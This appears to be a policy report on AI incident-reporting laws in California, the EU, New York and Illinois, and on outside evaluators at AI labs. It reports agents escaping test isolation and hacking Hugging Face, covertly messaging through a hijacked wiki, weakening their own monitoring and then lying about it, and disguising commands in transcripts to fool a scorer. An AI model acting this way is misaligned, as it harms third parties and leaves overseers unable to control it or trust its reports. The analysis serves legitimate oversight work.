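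The vetoed SB 1047 had a lower reporting threshold. It would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. The July attack would have been more likely to qualify under that bill, because nobody had to be hurt first. Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

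A report under SB 53 would not have told the public much in any case. The law exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and employees' reports to the attorney general from public records requests. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. Legislators argued that releasing incident reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response. That concern is fair while a vulnerability remains unfixed, but much weaker a year later.

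### What OpenAI published and what came out late

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". On 26 August it published a report acknowledging that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised both Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. It said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also commissioned and published an independent report.

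The public therefore learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure than it would have from a confidential filing. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret, because the victim had found it first. Other cases give a better idea of what happens when the victim does not know about the attack.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

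In a similar case in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). After reviewing this and other cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

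Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit, lists further targets, including a digital library at the University of New Mexico that agents tried to hack and vote-count data in Georgia that an agent reached by bypassing a paywall.

SB 53 would not have shortened any of these delays. It requires a developer to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services or, in an emergency, to another suitable authority, but not to the victim. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify people, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the breach. This gap is easier to defend when the incident is a harmless spam message than when it is a breach of a health database.

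### California's lawsuit

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company it controls.

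The cover page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal grounds, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against interfering with rights that a community shares, and California has also used it against makers of lead paint. The state did not need SB 53 to sue, but SB 53 could still play a part because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

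Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public with its repeated assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its published framework, but not for breaking an unpublished policy unless the framework incorporates it. If the state can show that OpenAI broke a commitment in the framework itself, it would have a direct case. If the broken rules were purely internal, it would have to argue that breaking them made OpenAI's public assurances misleading.

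The penalties it is seeking look even smaller than SB 53's. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, gives the figure as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control once against each of the two defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

However, courts can count violations differently in deception cases. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had calculated the penalties under this law and a related advertising law by counting misleading communications one by one. OpenAI has made its safety assurances to a very large audience. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and seeks a court order to change how it tests its models, which could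 affect the company more than any fine.

The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. Hugging Face bore some of that cost in July because it had to detect and investigate the attack.

### The dispute over subpoenas

The state and OpenAI also disagree about how much the company has handed over. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigations by withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He says it answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

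OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. He cited OpenAI's technical report, the independent report, the company's notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Philadelphia case supports that last point, but it is a weak defence against the charge of misleading the public.

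The state has an incentive to describe an ordinary dispute over documents as stonewalling, and companies often begin by producing as little as they can. A judge can settle the matter by checking what the subpoenas requested. Even so, the dispute shows how a subpoena improves on SB 53's reporting duty by letting the attorney general ask about incidents that no definition covers and go to court if the answer is inadequate.

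### Nineteen, 27 and more than 80

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A month later the state said OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint compares this with 27 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The count may have risen from 19 to 27 because OpenAI published more incidents during that month.

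OpenAI had made about a third of its losses of control public by mid-November if all three figures count the same kind of event, but it's not clear that they do. The larger figure covers losses of control during testing. The published cases cover misbehaviour more broadly, and some of OpenAI's disclosures concern agents doing routine work inside the company. One published case could also include several losses of control. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and could count as one incident or several.

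The number of events counted can vary enormously with the definition used. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs refer to reports that several AI companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of events in which models acted without human intervention. Some of these may be trivial. A standard definition would let outsiders compare companies, but SB 53 provides one only for events so severe that no known case clearly qualifies.

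The best candidate for a required report may be an episode that drew less attention than the July attack. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The episode meets most of SB 53's fourth clause because it happened outside an evaluation and involved both deception and monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report it depends on whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI thought the cause could be benign over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The public has no right to see any report the company may have filed.

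### Other authorities and private plaintiffs

A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded more transparency from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", whereas California describes agents escaping from a research environment in its complaint. The difference matters under SB 53 because OpenAI had to publish a transparency report only if it had made the model available to others.

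In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Like Bonta, the FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. No federal law specifically requires frontier developers to report safety incidents, but the FTC can act against any company that misleads its customers.

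The private suit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other organisations names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and asks a court to stop violations of the same Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs could not sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can enforce its penalties. They rely heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers of AI. One quotation comes from the amended registration statement that Anthropic had filed that week for its stock market listing. Securities law required Anthropic to disclose its risks to investors, and the statement warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

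### Whether the law failed

There is a strong case that SB 53 failed its first test on incident reporting. Hundreds of agents escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, but the law did not require a report. Hugging Face discovered the attack, OpenAI chose to publish an account of it, and an investigation under older legal powers produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control, all without relying on SB 53's reporting duty.

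A reporting system is most useful before a catastrophe, when a near miss can still reveal a weakness, which is why aviation regulators collect near misses. This weakens the defence that the law was meant for catastrophes and that the events of July did not amount to one. A low threshold could overwhelm a small office with minor reports, but the volume looks manageable. Eighty reports from one developer is very few compared with the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in a year. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside computer system would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases without requiring anyone to estimate catastrophic risk.

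The more favourable reading is that public promises gave prosecutors and the public a standard to hold OpenAI to. The state's deception claim does rest on comparing what the company said with what it did, as did the Midas Project's complaint. SB 53 is only partly responsible for this, because consumer law already prohibited deception and OpenAI had been making safety assurances for years. The legislature noted in the act that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer protect itself by promising nothing. It has to publish a framework, and breaking that framework violates the law even if no customer was misled.

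That could become valuable if competition or legal advice pushed companies towards silence, and the lawsuits of November 2026 give their lawyers a good reason to advise it. The law requires companies to publish something but lets them promise less. A developer that loses a deception case could lawfully rewrite its framework in vaguer terms, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

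There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has made any developer behave more safely. OpenAI tightened its testing after Hugging Face caught its agents, and Anthropic cut off internet access after finding its own incidents, so both companies were responding to particular failures. Bonta's suit may provide better evidence if the court examines whether OpenAI followed its published framework, which would be the first serious outside check of such a framework.

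## Reporting rules in the European Union, New York and Illinois

OpenAI did not have to tell California about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but it did report the attack to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The EU's AI Act has a lower reporting threshold than California's SB 53 and gives its regulator far more power to follow up, but most of what developers file stays confidential. New York and Illinois have largely copied California's rules.

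### What developers send to the AI Office

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so a small company with a very large model has the same duties as Google. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then.

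Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that fills in the details, and the Commission approved it in 2025. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other developers more requests for information.

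Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The report includes the test results and the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with some redactions. The Code calls only for summaries, and only where publishing them would help assess or reduce systemic risk. The main document the Act itself requires every developer to publish is a summary of its training data.

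The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives developers two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. None of these categories requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. As in California, the reporting period begins only when the developer learns of the incident.

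The Code also refers to near misses, which the Act does not mention. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss from an updated model report, even if the developer never had to report it as an incident.

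### The AI Office's powers and staff

Before 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for withholding information, but Article 101 of the Act sets 3 per cent for that as well. If OpenAI earned $10 billion every quarter, as it reportedly did in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be

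0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

That is 1,200 times SB 53's limit for a single violation. *L* in the deterrence condition is therefore large in Europe, but *d* and *a*, the chances that the office finds a violation and acts on it, are uncertain.

The Next Web counted 36 people in the responsible unit when the powers took effect. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

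The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, suggests that fines will come slowly. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. The platform team had more staff than the AI Office has, and years of experience in competition cases. Christoph thinks the early investigations nevertheless led platforms to take compliance more seriously.

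### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026), concludes that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably fell outside the reporting duty. The disagreement is about whether the Act covers a model still in testing, and how much harm makes an incident serious.

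The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market, and its incident duties apply to developers of models already on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal one it had never released. Küsters concludes that developers have no clear channel for reporting such a case. He sees the gap as structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He thinks aviation handles this better because independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

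There are three arguments that the duty did apply. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were operating on another company's servers. This argument is fairly weak, because the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets out to do. Second, Commission guidelines from 2025 treat everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as a single model, so an experimental version of a released model could count as already on the market. Third, "chiefly" suggests that other models took part, and OpenAI may have released some of them.

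The EU's harm requirement is easier to meet than California's. An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If any of the five customer datasets that the agents accessed contained personal data, the intrusion may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU. The attack also fits well into the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline.

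Much of this depends on circumstances that could easily differ next time. Suppose a model from a new training run escapes, spends a week on other organisations' computers and damages nothing. The developer could argue that the model was not on the market and that the incident was not serious, although regulators would learn as much from it as from the July attack. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but there seems to be little reason for it to cover one that has reached another company's servers.

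OpenAI's decision to report does not settle the legal question, because a signatory can report without accepting that it had to. Hennis quotes the Code's assurance that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This assurance gives companies less reason to argue that a doubtful case falls below the threshold.

### Enforcement since August

Two other OpenAI incidents tested the duty in September. Outside researchers found that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Other researchers then disclosed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks.

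A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. News reports conflict about the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed receiving a report. The Commission would not tell reporters when the filing had arrived, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had reported without undue delay. Euractiv wrote later in September that OpenAI had not filed a report on the wiki, and suggested that the company was reading "serious incident" narrowly.

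The AI Office has since begun to use its powers. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were not enough (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, based on Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Virkkunen said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

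*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. As of late November, the Commission had not announced a fine. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power to question developers, so Attorney General Bonta had to use subpoenas.

### New York's RAISE Act

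New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became weaker after the legislature first passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also limited the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

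The most important change was to the definition of an incident. Under the 2025 bill, as under California's vetoed SB 1047, an event that harmed no one could count as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shows that the amended act instead uses the categories in California's enacted law, including the clause about models that deceive their developer. An attack like July's would therefore raise the same doubts in New York as in California.

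New York improves on California by giving developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It may also have more expertise, because the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has taken reports of cyberattacks from banks and insurers on the same 72-hour deadline since 2017. Members of the public can also report an incident, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. This could be useful in cases like the wiki and RubyGems, which outsiders discovered.

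### Illinois and its audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act has the same thresholds, fines and 72-hour deadline as New York's law. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which neither of the other states does. The Act sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the results (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

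Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. The law's audits should make false claims of compliance riskier, but they check each developer against a framework it wrote itself, so a developer with a vague framework will pass easily. The audits and the duty to publish a framework start on 1 January 2028. Incident reporting starts a year earlier, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft.

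| | European Union | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Incident deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 72 hours; 24 if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 if people are in imminent danger |
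| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

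### Telling the public or telling a regulator

A regulator can read information that would be dangerous to publish, such as how agents escaped from a test environment or detailed test results on biological weapons. It can also compel answers, as the AI Office has started to do, while a reader of a published framework can only complain or try to get a prosecutor to act.

The weakness of disclosure to regulators is that few people read the reports, and outsiders can't tell whether those few are doing their job. Politicians may also want the regulators to go slowly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found that worries about competitiveness and limits on staff and money had slowed the AI Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has also criticised the enforcement as inadequate.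 This doesn't prove that companies have captured the AI Office, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether it was captured or just discreet.

Public information has also helped the regulator. Outside researchers, not the AI Office, exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly argues for combining companies' disclosures with government checks in the United States.

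Reporting to a regulator and disclosing to the public work better together. A regulator could receive the full incident report within days, while the public got the date, the type of incident and the number of organisations affected. Technical details could follow once the developer had fixed the flaw. Publishing the date alone would let outsiders check for undue delay and give attackers almost no useful information.

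Stricter rules in one place can also lead developers to shift their activity elsewhere. GovAI notes that frontier developers have sometimes released models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. Regulation may not explain every delay, but the Act's incident duties depend on market release, so a company can avoid them for a given model by keeping it off the EU market. The three American states face less risk of this, because a developer can hardly avoid all of them and still sell across the country.

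### Compelled speech

American disclosure laws, unlike Europe's, can be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can fairly easily require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. If a law makes a company express opinions on a contested subject, the state has to meet a much stricter test, which it usually fails.

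X, formerly Twitter, used this argument against a California law that made large social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment because they forced a company to take positions on controversial questions. The state called the law a transparency measure, but the court did not find that sufficient. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts.

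xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025 over a different law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. That ruling was only preliminary, but it suggests that courts may treat facts about how a company built its product differently from its views on hate speech.

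Frontier safety laws lie somewhere between these two cases. A requirement to report that a model broke into a server on a certain date should be fairly easy to defend, because the report is factual and goes to an authority in confidence. A requirement to write a safety framework is more open to challenge, because a developer has to explain how it judges catastrophic risk, and some developers think that risk is exaggerated. The states can reply that a company may write that it considers the risk negligible, provided it honestly describes what it does. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because it requires openness without letting the state decide which models or outputs are good.

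### Federal attempts to override the states

Opponents of state AI laws also want Congress to pass a federal law that overrides them (pre-emption). In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that the country needed a national framework to compete, and warned against "the Europeanization of American technology policy". Companies complain that complying with 50 different laws would be expensive, especially for small firms.

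The cost argument is weak against these laws because they are nearly identical and apply only to companies that train the largest models, with most duties reserved for those earning over $500 million. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider the convergence more important than the remaining differences. OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis for a national standard and calls the approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A developer can meet the shortest deadline everywhere, although Illinois's audit adds a real cost.

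Congress has so far resisted overriding state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. One argument is that states may not regulate commerce across the country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California rule on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

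Federal policy was still unsettled in November 2026, when GovAI was advising California on how to implement SB 53 and hoped the results would inform a federal law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month. According to surveys that Uuk cites, this was partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The Democratic win probably makes a moratorium on state AI laws without a federal replacement less likely, but Congress could still pass a disclosure law that replaces the states' own.

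All three state laws already let developers comply through a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. Illinois will accept one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. Congress could override that condition by pre-empting the Illinois law outright. Developers would then have to undergo audits only if the federal law required them.

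## Outside assessors inside AI companies and public transparency scores

Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, and neither California nor New York requires frontier developers to let outsiders check their safety claims. Some developers have voluntarily filled in reports for academics who grade their openness, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work inside their companies. The scrutiny they accepted and what they withheld suggest what a legal duty could add.

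### A score out of 100

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched it in October 2023. They wrote 100 indicators covering how a company builds a model, the model itself and how people use it. One indicator, for example, is whether the company discloses the wages it pays for data labour. A company gets a point for each indicator it meets. Bommasani and colleagues (2023) said in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that they hoped to encourage companies to share more and to track which ones were becoming more open.

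The ten companies in the index's first edition averaged 37 points, with the best scoring between 47 and 54 and the worst 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Six months later the average was 58, but the researchers had asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for public information themselves, as they did in 2023. Each company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also records that only 14 of the 19 companies contacted supplied reports, so the average leaves out the other five.

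In December 2025 the average fell to 40. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) calls this a deterioration and finds companies most secretive about their training data and training compute. But the researchers had revised the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They had also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged under 22 points. Six companies appear in all three editions:

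| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40 |

The six companies lost 11 points between 2024 and 2025, compared with 18 for the full list, so a good part of the overall drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. The rest reflects both harder indicators and less openness, and nobody can separate the two from the totals alone.

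Differences between companies in the same year are more informative, because all the companies were scored on the same indicators. AlgeriaTech News' *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that IBM rose from 64 to 95 under the harder version, while Meta lost almost half its points and Mistral fell from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. A mandate would at least set a minimum level of disclosure for companies whose priorities change.

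The index measures what companies publish, though, and a company can publish a lot about a dangerous model. Some indicators, like the one on wages, also have little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Promises to the White House

Sixteen AI companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration negotiated from 2023, including outside testing of models and protection of their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke each commitment into specific criteria and scored the companies on public evidence that they had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

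A company that scores zero may have kept its promise to guard its model weights without saying so publicly, and there are decent reasons not to disclose security measures. A reader who relies on public evidence cannot tell whether the company kept its promise, but someone inside the company might be able to.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*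 (2026) reports that they use company equipment and internal tools, but that Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings.

These are better terms than METR had a few months earlier. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company read a private report about itself and then approved which non-public information METR could release.

Anthropic has still used its power to redact heavily. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In it, the evaluators write that they could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, since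 competitors would want to know what makes AI research faster. METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it implies.

Outside assessors with private access can still correct the public record. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was arguably true, so a law against false statements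 would probably not have covered it.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman responded to Amodei's promise by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November fall short of that pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with an agreed subject.

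A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

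Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. This restriction is serious because an internal model was behind most of the July attack.

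In exchange, Transluce can tell the public what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hold up a release, receives an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication, and can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

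### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July attack is the best example so far of what outsiders can find out on a company's terms. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions that the two sides agreed in advance, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI also asked whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR concluded that it had, partly because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test's target programs could not be broken into in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

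OpenAI gave the team access to nine researchers, a copy of the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI had already revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026). METR showed how large the operation was. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) notes that people had thought only one or two agents were involved. METR also described how agents learned to make a transcript display one command while they ran another. It found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, all small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Assessors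 also read those transcripts, so the trick could one day undermine an investigation like this one.

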